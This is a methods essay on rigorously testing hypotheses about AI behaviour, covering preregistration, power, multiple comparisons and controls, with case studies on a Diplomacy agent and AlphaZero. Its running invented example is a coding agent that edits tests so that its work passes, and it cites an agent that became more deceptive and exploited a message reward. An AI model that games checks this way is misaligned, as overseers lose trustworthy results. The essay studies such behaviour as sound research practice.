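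Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on an image network in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the first one's internal activity into many features, ideally with only a few active at a time. Participants looked at five bird photographs that strongly activated one feature, each overlaid with a grid of 16 squares marked as low, medium or high activation. They wrote down what the feature seemed to respond to, then predicted the activation of every square in ten more photographs, five with high activation and five chosen at random. They did this for two features, one for branches and one for water.

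Most of the 16 people in the analysis correctly identified what the feature responded to, but they had more trouble predicting how strongly it would respond. The average correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A correct description such as "tree branches" can still leave a reader unsure how strongly the feature will respond to a twig or a trunk. The researchers found that the seven people who recognised all or almost all of the photographs in which the feature was inactive had written more detailed descriptions.

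This check was easier than the one an expert study needs. The same people wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so they could use impressions they hadn't written down. The researchers recruited 21 people but left out those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, which probably raised the averages. They don't describe the participants as experts. Two features are also too few to show how well people can make such predictions in general.

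For the invented agent, a program can count lines, so a hypothesis about the number of lines doesn't need a second person to apply it. A second person would be more useful for checking the hypothesis that the agent edits the tests when the error message is cluttered. A new engineer could read the hypothesis, look at pairs of open tasks she hasn't seen, and pick the task in each pair on which the agent edited the tests more often. Guessing would be right about half the time. Asking her to predict single runs would be less informative, because if clutter raised the rate from 20% to 30%, the best guess for every run would still be that the agent won't edit the tests.

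An experienced engineer may also predict well from her own knowledge, so another group should make the same predictions without seeing the statement. If the group with the statement predicts better, then readers can apply the statement and it describes a real pattern. That doesn't show that clutter is the cause, because cluttered messages might come from harder bugs.

### What to preregister

Once the statement is clear, the researcher can preregister the test. For the padded error messages, the record should contain:

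- the hypothesis, its rivals and the result that each predicts;
- who proposed the hypothesis and when, which traces and results they had seen, and whether the researcher had prompted them;
- the dated list of closed tasks, and how the researcher chose them;
- the version and settings of the agent, the instructions, the added log output and the number of runs per task;
- the definition of an edited test, and who will apply it without knowing which version of the task they are looking at;
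- the unit of analysis, the smallest effect of interest, and the results that will count for the hypothesis, against it or neither way;
- the rules for leaving out runs, such as those that crash;
- the number of tasks, and any correction for testing several hypotheses.

Readers need to know who proposed the hypothesis to judge whether the data are really new, although its origin doesn't affect whether it is true. Suppose the engineer who made the remark had spent months watching the agent work on a public collection of tasks, and the closed tasks came from the same collection. She might have got the idea from the closed tasks, even if she read only open traces during the study.

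*Reproducibility* (2025) says that AI publication venues do not require preregistration. It also cites a survey in which researchers said that preregistration could add stress and make projects longer, but recommended it overall.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, although some people think it makes little sense then. A researcher can easily keep trying new set-ups until one works, and readers will never know about the others. If the message's length had no effect and she tried 20 kinds of padding in separate experiments, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%. Preregistration helps an honest researcher, who may not remember how many versions she tried, but it can't stop a dishonest one from running the experiment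 first and registering it afterwards.

Another objection is that fixing plans early stifles discovery. Many of the most interesting findings about neural networks were unplanned, and a researcher who commits to counting edited tests may overlook something stranger in the same runs. This is a good reason not to preregister the expert sessions in detail, or to register a test before anyone knows much about the behaviour. But preregistration still allows exploration. The researcher can try different kinds of padding on the open tasks before she fixes the plan, and she can examine the test results however she likes afterwards, as long as she labels what she finds as exploratory.

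A fixed plan can lead to discoveries, because it makes failures harder to explain away. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of how small language models work internally, set numerical pass marks before the analysis. It credits three of its most useful results to clear failures to meet them.

A drawback of preregistration is that the researcher can't use the same runs to confirm a pattern she first notices in them. For example, if she notices that the agent stops running the tests altogether when messages are long, she needs closed tasks that she hasn't used yet to confirm it. It's therefore wise to keep some back from the first experiment.

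## Testing the hypotheses on new data

A pattern that stands out in a set of traces will usually still be there in a significance test on the same traces. Suppose the researcher in the invented study checks whether 20 independent features of the open tasks, such as the programming language and the length of the error message, affect how often the agent edits the tests, and in fact none of them does. There is still a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

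If she picks the most impressive feature and tests it again on the same tasks, it will pass again, because the numbers haven't changed. On the closed tasks, its chance of passing falls back to 5%. An engineer who reads traces also picks out whatever looks most impressive, but nobody knows how many features she considered and dismissed. Pu and Kay (2018) recall in *The garden of forking paths in visualization* that the statistician John Tukey called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmatory.

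### How often exploration misleads

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people mistake noise for a pattern. They generated the data, which described sleep and shopping habits, so they knew which patterns were real. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) describes their participants as 28 moderately experienced analysts, who used a charting program to look for reliable observations. One participant noted that people over 55 seemed to sleep less than younger people. Over 60% of the participants' insights were false.

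Garg and Wang (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, a set of lecture slides on the experiment, give more of the design. Participants thought aloud while they worked and later watched a recording and explained each insight. The researchers turned the insights into precise statements and checked them against the process that had generated the data, using samples of 100 million records where necessary. They then tried three ways of weeding out the false ones:

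| Test | Share of the insights that passed but were false |
|---|---|
| On the data that had suggested the insight | 11% |
| On newly generated data | 4.6% |
| On the original data, with a correction for every comparison the participant had made | 6% |

Even testing on the old data removed most of the false insights, because many of them were too weak to pass any test. But about twice as many false insights passed as in tests on new data.

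The correction in the last row worked nearly as well as new data, but it required a list of everything the participants had compared. They wrote down about 5.5 insights each and made another 22 unreported comparisons, which the researchers reconstructed from video, speech and eye movements. Few organisers of an expert study could do that. *VizRec* (2018), which describes a program that recommends charts, calls an independent sample the simplest and safest solution, but impractical for a program that tries so many charts that it would soon run out of data. An expert study doesn't have that problem, since most of its tasks remain unopened.

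The 60% figure shouldn't be applied to other studies. The sleep data had ten attributes and five real relationships, so 40 of the 45 possible pairs were unrelated, and participants had many chances to be wrong. They also couldn't draw on knowledge of the subject, as an experienced engineer can. Showing people how uncertain a pattern is while they explore may help. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and insights*, found that people made fewer false discoveries with displays of uncertainty than with no correction for multiple comparisons.

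### How many runs the test needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose that on the closed tasks the invented agent edits the tests in 10% of runs when error messages are short (p₁) and in 20% when they are long (p₂). If every run is independent of the others, the number of runs needed for each message length is about

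n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

The runs won't be independent if the researcher runs the agent ten times on each task. An agent that edits the tests once on a nasty bug is likely to do so again on the same bug, so the tenth run adds less information than the first. Suppose the correlation between runs on the same task (ρ) is 0.2. If she gives short messages to one set of tasks and long messages to another, with *m* = 10 runs per task, she has to multiply the number of runs by

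1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

This comes to about 549 runs, or 55 tasks, for each message length, and 110 tasks in total. Running each task more often would not help much. Because the tasks differ, she would need about 40 tasks per message length even with unlimited runs.

It is better to give both message lengths to the same tasks. A nasty bug then leads to more edited tests in both conditions, and most of its influence disappears when she subtracts one result from the other. How much she gains depends on *r*, the correlation between a task's tendency to produce edited tests with a short message and its tendency with a long one:

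runs per message length = 196 × [(1 − ρ) + mρ(1 − r)]

| Design, with ten runs per task and message length | Runs per message length | Tasks in total |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each length | 549 | 110 |
| Same tasks, r = 0.5 | 353 | 36 |
| Same tasks, r = 1 | 157 | 16 |

She can estimate ρ and *r* roughly from a pilot on the open tasks. When the formula gives a number as small as 16 tasks, that number is slightly too low, so she should add some. She should also mix runs of the two conditions instead of doing all the short messages on Monday and all the long ones on Tuesday, since a company that hosts a model can change it without notice. She then calculates one difference per task and uses the spread of those differences to calculate the confidence interval.

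All these numbers are for ruling out a difference of zero, but her hypothesis was that long messages add at least five percentage points. With 196 independent runs per message length and an observed difference of ten points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 17, which excludes zero but includes values below five. If the true difference is ten points, an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds five requires four times as many runs, or about 140 tasks in the paired design with *r* = 0.5. It is better to work this out before using up the closed tasks.

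### What counts as one observation

Running one agent many times teaches a researcher about that agent but hardly anything about others, so whether she needs more runs or more agents depends on the claim she wants to make.

| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| This trained agent edits the tests more often when messages are long. | Runs, spread over many tasks |
| Agents trained by this recipe do so. | Training, from different random starting values (seeds) |
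| Coding agents in general do so. | The test, on many different models |

Two networks trained by the same recipe can differ a good deal. The 15 copies of Inception in the shape-bias study varied noticeably in their scores, and copies of AlphaZero trained from different seeds preferred different opening moves. A researcher with one copy cannot estimate that variation. For the last claim in the table, five models from one developer may provide less evidence than five independent models would, because they probably share training data and methods.

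*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2023) lists 13 earlier papers that looked for human-like behaviour in language models, on subjects such as reasoning errors and the understanding of other minds. Only five reported significance levels. According to Roberts and colleagues, none studied a population of models, so readers couldn't tell whether the model tested was typical.

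Training dozens of large models is expensive, so Roberts and colleagues built each population from one trained model. They made 50 copies of it and switched off a different random selection of about a tenth of the neurons in each. Each copy kept the same selection throughout an experiment, so its answers could be treated as those of a single participant. One experiment tested whether models, like people, treat some members of a category as more typical than others. The correlation between people's typicality rankings and the probabilities the models assigned was weaker in the populations than in the original models. They conclude that single models tend to exaggerate such effects.

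The altered copies can show whether a behaviour survives small disturbances, but they all come from the same training run, so they can't show what a second run would have produced. The study's confidence intervals are much narrower for the populations than for single models, which Roberts and colleagues present as an advantage. Some of that precision is doubtful, because 50 altered copies of one network are closer to 50 runs of that network than to 50 independently trained networks.

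Most organisers of expert studies lack the resources to retrain the network, but they can still make the first claim in the table, which is often the one a developer cares about.

### Testing several hypotheses at once

Testing on new data removes the bias of choosing a pattern in hindsight, but a researcher who tests five hypotheses still has five chances of a false positive. Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of making even one false claim in the whole set. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among the hypotheses that pass the test.

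Suppose the five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20. A p-value is the chance, if there is no effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Both methods sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its own threshold.

| p-value | Holm threshold | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | passes | 1/5 × 0.05 = 0.01 | passes |
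| 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | passes | 2/5 × 0.05 = 0.02 | passes |
| 0.03 | 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167 | fails | 3/5 × 0.05 = 0.03 | passes |
| 0.04 | not compared | fails | 4/5 × 0.05 = 0.04 | passes |
| 0.20 | not compared | fails | 5/5 × 0.05 = 0.05 | fails |

Holm's method checks the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first failure, so two hypotheses pass. Benjamini-Hochberg finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold, here 0.04, and passes that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. Four hypotheses pass, the same number as without correction.

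*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) argues that limiting the chance of any false claim is too pessimistic for exploration, and that controlling the false discovery rate suits it better. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons*, a set of statistics notes, gives the example of brain scans with about 16,000 tests, one for each small region. Marking one or two regions by mistake would probably do no harm. The invented study has a handful of hypotheses, and a developer might redesign the agent because of any one of them, so Holm's method seems the better choice. If the researcher were screening 200 features to choose some for a further experiment, Benjamini-Hochberg would miss fewer real effects.

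She also has to decide which tests belong to the set. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a program in which one language model proposes a hypothesis, another tests it, and the first then revises it. After *T* versions, a hypothesis has to reach a p-value below 0.05/*T*. This correction sensibly counts the revisions, since each is another chance to succeed, but it doesn't count the many different hypotheses with which the program starts afresh. The program also revises each hypothesis after seeing how the last version did on the data, whereas standard corrections assume that the set of tests was fixed independently of the data, as *VizRec* points out. The preregistered list in the expert study avoids both problems.

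### Paired answers and the Diplomacy study

If each task is run once per message length, it produces a pair of yes-or-no answers, and the exact McNemar test is a simple way to analyse these pairs. For example, the invented agent could work on 100 closed tasks in this way.

| | Long message: tests edited | Long message: tests not edited |
|---|---|---|
| **Short message: tests edited** | 6 | 4 |
| **Short message: tests not edited** | 15 | 75 |

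The agent did the same thing with both messages on 81 tasks, so these tasks favour neither length. The test uses only the other 19, called discordant pairs. If length made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of four heads or fewer in 19 tosses is just under 1%. A split of 4 to 15 would have been equally surprising, so the test doubles that chance, giving a p-value of about 0.02.

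The pairs have to be independent. If 100 pairs came from only ten tasks, with ten pairs each, the test would still count them as 100 independent observations and give a p-value that is too small. When tasks are run repeatedly, it is safer to average the differences within each task and test those averages.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this test to see whether machine-written hypotheses help people recognise how an agent changed during training. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often break them. The model played many games, and training adjusted it to earn more reward.

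Some hypotheses, such as that the agent became more deceptive, came from language models that had summarised the game records. Others came from a sparse autoencoder attached to a separate language model that read the records. The researchers used some of the autoencoder's features individually and grouped others by theme. One group captured the agent's growing habit of posing as an emperor.

Three developers who had built and debugged the training system rated 54 of these hypotheses without knowing where each had come from. Yan and colleagues then gave three language models pairs of short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. The models answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. A hypothesis passed if it raised their accuracy and the McNemar test gave a p-value below 0.05.

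| Source of the hypotheses | Share of expert ratings that were "helpful" | Share of hypotheses that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries by language models | 90% | 21% |
| Grouped features | 85% | 90% |
| Single features | 63% | 45% |

The experts rated the summaries highest, but the summaries did worst when people had to use them. This may be partly because the passages were only 250 tokens long, too short to show a change in overall strategy. Still, their approval was a poor predictor of whether a hypothesis would help with this task.

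In a second study, 32 people did the same kind of task. Each was supposed to answer five questions without a hypothesis, then the same five with one. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time, about what guessing would give. Eight of the 18 hypotheses raised accuracy, seven of the 12 from features and one of the six from summaries. Accuracy ranged from 100% among people told that the agent increasingly divided the map into "your area" and "my area" to zero among those told that it had less and less trouble submitting its orders.

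The results for individual hypotheses rest on very few answers. The study collected 277, or about eight per hypothesis in each condition. An exact McNemar test needs at least six discordant pairs to give a p-value below 0.05; five that all point the same way give 0.06. Yan and colleagues mention no correction for the 18 tests. Every gain they list equals, within rounding, the accuracy with the hypothesis minus 48%, so they seem to have compared each hypothesis with the overall baseline rather than with the answers to its own pairs.

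The way Yan and colleagues chose the passages is also a problem. When a hypothesis was that some behaviour increased, they took the late passage from places where the behaviour occurred, but chose the early one at random. A participant could then pick the right passage by recognising the behaviour, even if it was just as common early in training. In the language-model version, they also tried choosing both passages at random, and the average gains were similar, which is reassuring. But the passages seem to come from the same training run that suggested the hypotheses, so the study provides little evidence about whether another agent trained in this way would start to pose as an emperor.

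### Changing the suspected cause

Testing on new data doesn't rule out a confounder that is also present in those data. Sengupta and colleagues give an example from speeches in the US Congress, where earlier programs had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker. The pattern held on speeches that weren't used to find it. But the phrase is associated with the majority party, and Republicans held the majority for most of the speeches in the collection. The effect reverses in sessions when they didn't. A larger sample from the same collection would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

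The researcher can rule out such confounders by changing the suspected cause and holding everything else fixed, as with the padded error messages. Where that isn't possible, as with the difficulty of a bug, assigning the cause at random may help, because other differences then tend to even out. Sengupta and colleagues did something like this when they tested one set of hypotheses with a consumer company, in an experiment on what leads people to sign up on a form. They report a 344% increase.

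Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test hypotheses about single neurons in image networks. Their program collects the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly and proposes descriptions of what they have in common. For one neuron, it proposed both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Both descriptions fitted the photographs, so choosing between them required new pictures. The program had an image generator draw pictures from each description and counted how many activated the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs did. This was true of 98% of the pictures of curly coats but only 26% of the pictures of beards.

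Testing a description on newly generated pictures is much better than checking how well it fits the original photographs, but other features of the picture can change too. An image generator prompted for a curly dense coat will probably produce a whole dog, so the neuron could be responding to something else about the dog. Pictures of the same animal, first with a curly coat and then with a straight one, would come closer to isolating the effect of the coat. The generated pictures can also look unlike the network's usual inputs. The average success rate was 75% on a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84% on one trained on ordinary scenes.

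The study's main result also shows how easily selection can bias a test. Ji and colleagues report an average success rate of 86%, about 1.5 times that of the best earlier method, but they averaged only the descriptions that had scored at or above the overall average. With all descriptions included, the rate was 73%, still well above the earlier method's 58%. They could have removed the doubt about the 86% by testing the descriptions they kept on new pictures.

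A researcher can also test a hypothesis by switching the neuron off. When Ji and colleagues did this to a neuron that responded mainly to cats' eyes, the network became worse at recognising cats and their relatives, with less effect on other categories. Testing whether this neuron helps the network recognise cats by their eyes requires both the generated pictures, which show what activates the neuron, and the intervention, which shows whether the network uses it.

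Yan and colleagues also intervened, by telling an untrained agent to behave in ten of the ways they had found in the trained one. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They describe ten games with these instructions and ten without, and report a p-value of 0.006. With that many games, the same averages and spreads would give a p-value just above 0.05; the reported value fits 20 games in each condition. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't show which instructions helped, because the agent received all ten at once.

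During training, the agent received a small reward for each message it sent in part of the game, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate entries in its diary, which earned no reward. Yan and colleagues infer that the habit spread from the rewarded action to a similar one, but this has not yet been tested with an intervention. Their explanation sounds plausible, though both kinds of duplicate could have another cause, such as a general tendency to repeat text that grew during training. Testing it would require training several agents with the message reward and several without it, then counting the duplicate diary entries in each group.

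### Positive and negative controls

An experiment can fail to find an effect because there isn't one or because something in the experiment is broken. A positive control, in which the cause is known, helps to distinguish the two. For the padding test, the researcher could instruct one version of the agent to edit the tests in some of the runs where the error message exceeds 100 lines. If the analysis finds no difference for that version, the researcher can't trust the same result for the ordinary agent. The program that delivers the messages might, for example, be cutting them off after 50 lines.

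An agent that edits the tests every time would show that the experimental setup works, but not that the setup could detect a difference of ten percentage points. A cause that experts already know for certain can also be used to check that the setup works. For a skin-cancer classifier, this might be a well-established sign of melanoma.

A negative control is a change that should make no difference. The simplest is to compare the ten-line message with itself by randomly labelling half the runs "A" and half "B". If the analysis keeps finding differences between the two halves, it is producing false positives, perhaps because it treats runs as independent when they aren't. A stricter negative control would add the 190 lines of log output to a file that the agent never opens. Adding them to the task description, which the agent does read, would instead test the rival explanation that any long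 text has the same effect as a long error message.

The second Diplomacy study had no control of this kind. Participants always saw the pairs without a hypothesis first, so they were looking at each pair for the second time when the hypothesis appeared. A group that received an irrelevant hypothesis the second time would have shown how much the second look alone helped. Similarly, the untrained Diplomacy agent may have played better just because it had ten more instructions to process. It would have been fairer to compare it with an agent given ten pieces of harmless but irrelevant advice than with one given none.

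### Reporting the results

A report that "long messages significantly increased test editing (p = 0.02)" leaves out most of what a developer wants to know. For the 100 invented tasks, the researcher could write:

The agent edited the tests on 21 of 100 tasks when the error message had 200 lines and on 10 of the same 100 when it had 10 lines. The difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 19; exact McNemar test, p = 0.02). This is evidence that the length of the message has an effect, but the effect could be smaller than five points, which we had set as the smallest effect of interest.

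Relative figures are often misunderstood, so the report should give both rates. A rise from 10% to 21% and one from 0.1% to 0.21% both more than double the rate, but the second would hardly matter to most users of the agent. The report should also state how many runs crashed in each condition, what the results of the controls were, and whether the analysis departed from the registered plan.

Significant results from small experiments need particular caution because they tend to overestimate the true difference. If the true rates are 10% and 20%, an experiment with 50 independent runs per message length has a power of only about 29%. The observed difference would have to be about 14 points to reach significance, so any significant result in the right direction would overestimate the true difference of 10 points. A follow-up experiment planned from that estimate would be too small.

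Researchers should also report the hypotheses that failed, because readers who see one success need to know whether it was the only hypothesis tested or the best of five. The report should separate the hypotheses that the data count against from those the data leave open. Developers can stop working on the first kind, but the researcher should put the second kind back on the list and note how many tasks a better test would need.

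When a hypothesis fails, the researcher can also ask the engineers, who may know why. One engineer might say she was thinking of older agents, which couldn't scroll through long output. This is a new possible explanation, and it needs its own test on tasks the researcher hasn't yet examined.

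## A chess champion reads AlphaZero's games

Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, read 300 games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of its training and said what he thought it had learned between those stages. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared his remarks with their measurements of the network and tested one remark in new games. Kramnik was also a co-author of the paper.

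AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses these outputs to look several moves ahead. Training adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the moves the search preferred and the results of the games. The researchers trained the network for a million steps and saved a copy, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps.

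### What the researchers measured

A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to recover a human concept from a network's internal activity. McGrath and colleagues used about 200 concepts. Some were as simple as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety, came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written a formula for each. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, and each turns a position into a list *z* of 16,384 numbers. For every concept, layer and checkpoint, the researchers looked for weights *w* and a constant *b* that made this estimate as accurate as possible:

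estimate of the concept = w·z + b

The researchers fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. Many concepts became much easier to recover after about 32,000 steps of AlphaZero's training.

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but the network may not use it. The researchers therefore also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from six of Stockfish's concepts:

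predicted evaluation = tanh(w₁c₁ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

The function tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Each weight shows how strongly the evaluation is associated with one concept when the other five stay the same. Material, the total worth of a player's pieces, began to predict the evaluation at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (roughly, how many squares the pieces attack) followed at about 32,000. These weights are correlations, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't distinguish a concept from something that accompanies it.

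### What Kramnik saw

Kramnik received a random sample of 100 games from each of three pairings and gave his assessment before he saw the other results. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, adds the outcomes of the games.

The checkpoint at 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000. Kramnik thought the earlier version valued the pieces only crudely, so it went into bad exchanges and lost material. The later version seemed to him to evaluate material well.

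The 64,000-step version won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik found it somewhat stronger in every respect, but thought the main difference was king safety when the two sides had different kinds of pieces or advantages. The weaker version overestimated its own attacks and underestimated its opponent's, especially when the opponent gave up material for a long-term attack.

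King safety came up again in the games between 64,000 and 128,000 steps. The later version could tell much better which attacks would work, so it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference in quiet positions and endgames. (The journal version gives this pairing as 52 wins, 20 draws and eight losses, which accounts for only 80 of the 100 games.)

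His account and the measurements both put material first and king safety later. The same mistake is unlikely to have affected both, because he read games that checkpoints of the network played against each other, while the researchers measured how the network responded to positions from human games.

But many chess players would have guessed this order. Beginners usually learn what the pieces are worth before they can judge an attack, and a player who keeps giving pieces away will lose even if their king is safe. If Kramnik's remark would fit almost any improving player, it is weak evidence that he noticed something particular to AlphaZero. He also had only three pairings to compare, so he could place the changes at only a few points in training.

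The agreement on timing is also less exact than it seems. When McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis on three training runs for the journal version, material already had a small but statistically significant weight at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility reached significance after 8,000 steps, but their weights rose substantially only from 32,000. Whether a concept appears early or late therefore depends on how large a weight counts as appearing. Space, a measure of the room for pieces near the centre, emerged late in the 2021 analysis but was among the earliest concepts in the new one.

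Kramnik's more specific remarks would have been harder to guess, and the researchers could have tested them. For example, they could have found the moves where the 32,000-step version began an attack and compared its evaluation at each one with the result of the game. If it overestimated its attacks, its results in those games should have been worse than it predicted, by a wider margin than in its other games. The weights in the formula can't show this, because a network can give king safety a large weight and still misjudge it.

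It would also have been useful to ask a few other grandmasters to guess the order of learning without seeing any games. If most had guessed material first and then king safety, the agreement would show little about the value of reading the games.

### Tactical and positional skill

Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skill before positional skill. Tactical play relies on short sequences of forcing moves that win material or give checkmate, while positional play relies on slow improvements that may only bring an advantage many moves later.

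McGrath and colleagues suggest a reason for this order. Early in training, the network gives all moves similar probabilities, so the search is spread over many moves and can't go deep. Once the network has learned to give bad moves low probabilities, the search can go deeper in the same time, which helps most in positional play.

To gather more evidence, Kramnik chose ten tactical and ten positional openings that chess theorists consider equal for both sides. The researchers had the checkpoints play 100 new games from each opening, at about a second per move. The table shows how the more trained checkpoint did.

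| Versions | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 0.891 | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 0.877 | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 0.706 | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 0.670 | 123 |

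The score counts a draw as half a win. On the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, a 100-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 0.64. The scores in the table and the calculations in the next four paragraphs are the author's arithmetic from the published results and do not appear in the paper.

If the games were independent, the difference between 0.891 and 0.877 would be about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The difference between 0.706 and 0.670 would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. But each set has only ten openings, and games from the same opening are likely to resemble each other. A correlation of just 0.01 between such games would reduce the 2.6 to about 1.8, which is no longer significant.

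The comparison also depends heavily on draws. Positional openings produced many more draws, which pull the score towards one half and so reduce the Elo gap. At 64,000 steps, the more trained version won 98% of decisive games in the positional openings and 95% in the tactical openings. At 128,000 steps, it won 91% and 81% respectively. The tactical openings may therefore show a larger Elo gap only because they are harder to draw.

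Even a reliable difference wouldn't show which skill came first. A larger tactical gap in both comparisons means, at most, that the network improved more at tactical openings during both periods. If tactical skill came first, tactical progress should be concentrated in the earlier period and positional progress in the later one. As a rough check, adding up the two Elo gaps puts about 71% of the tactical improvement and about 74% of the positional improvement in the earlier period. The difference is too small to mean much, but Kramnik's hypothesis predicts the opposite.

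The test also stopped too early to settle the question. Kramnik saw little positional difference between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, which could mean that positional skill had yet to develop or that the network already had most of it. A match between the 128,000-step version and the final one, at a million steps, could help distinguish the two. If positional skill comes late, the final version's advantage should be larger in the positional openings, after allowing for their higher rate of draws. The researchers could also test their explanation by giving the 32,000-step version more time per move. If shallow search holds back its positional play, the extra time should help most in the positional openings.

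McGrath and colleagues describe the difference between the two kinds of opening as marginal and call it "circumstantial evidence" that the network might acquire tactical skill "before or faster than" positional skill. They add that this is only one possible explanation and that Kramnik's remark points to further work. Their summary is fair, although the results fit "faster" better than "before". The main text of the journal version omits the opening test.

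### What a single network cannot tell

McGrath and colleagues give an example from the Ruy Lopez opening (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5) of how AlphaZero's preferences can depend on the random seed. Black's two main replies are to bring out the other knight (3…Nf6, the Berlin defence) or to attack the bishop with a pawn (3…a6). The table shows the probabilities that four separately trained networks assigned to each reply after a million training steps, before any search.

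| Training run | 3…Nf6 | 3…a6 | 3…Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

A researcher who had only the second network might ask an expert why AlphaZero prefers the Berlin defence. Kramnik, who made that defence popular among top players, could no doubt give excellent reasons for playing it, but they wouldn't explain the network's preference, because two other networks trained in the same way preferred the pawn move about as strongly.

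Many players now consider the two replies equally good, and McGrath and colleagues point out that the split between runs supports this view. A small early preference may grow during training, because the network learns from the moves its search chose, and its preferences guide that search. This would explain why each network strongly favours one of two nearly equal moves, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

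All the games Kramnik read came from one training run, so his remarks might describe how AlphaZero usually learns chess or only how it learned in that run. In another run, it might never go through a stage of overestimating its own attacks. The measurements are better evidence of what different runs have in common, because the probes gave similar results on a second run and the journal version's weights come from three. To test whether Kramnik's account applies more widely, the researchers could have given him games from a second run without telling him which checkpoints had played them, and asked him to order the versions and describe the differences.

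### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero's moves

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) also worked with top players, but they wanted to know instead whether grandmasters could learn ideas from AlphaZero that human players don't already use.

They looked for these ideas inside the network. AlphaZero's search compares many possible continuations of a game, and the researchers paired the one it chose with worse ones it had considered. A concept, in their sense, is a list of numbers *v* that satisfies

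v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ is the network's internal activity in the chosen continuation and *z*⁻ its activity in a worse one. For concepts the chosen continuation avoids, the inequality is reversed. The method also keeps the entries of *v* small overall, which tends to make most of them zero.

Many lists of numbers can meet this condition without being useful, so the researchers trained an earlier checkpoint on positions that illustrated each concept. They kept the concept only if this checkpoint then agreed more often with the fully trained network on other positions of the same kind. They also removed concepts that they could reconstruct just as well from the network's activity on human games as from its activity on AlphaZero's own games.

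Four grandmasters then each solved chess puzzles based on three or four concepts. They next saw the continuations AlphaZero had chosen, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
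| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

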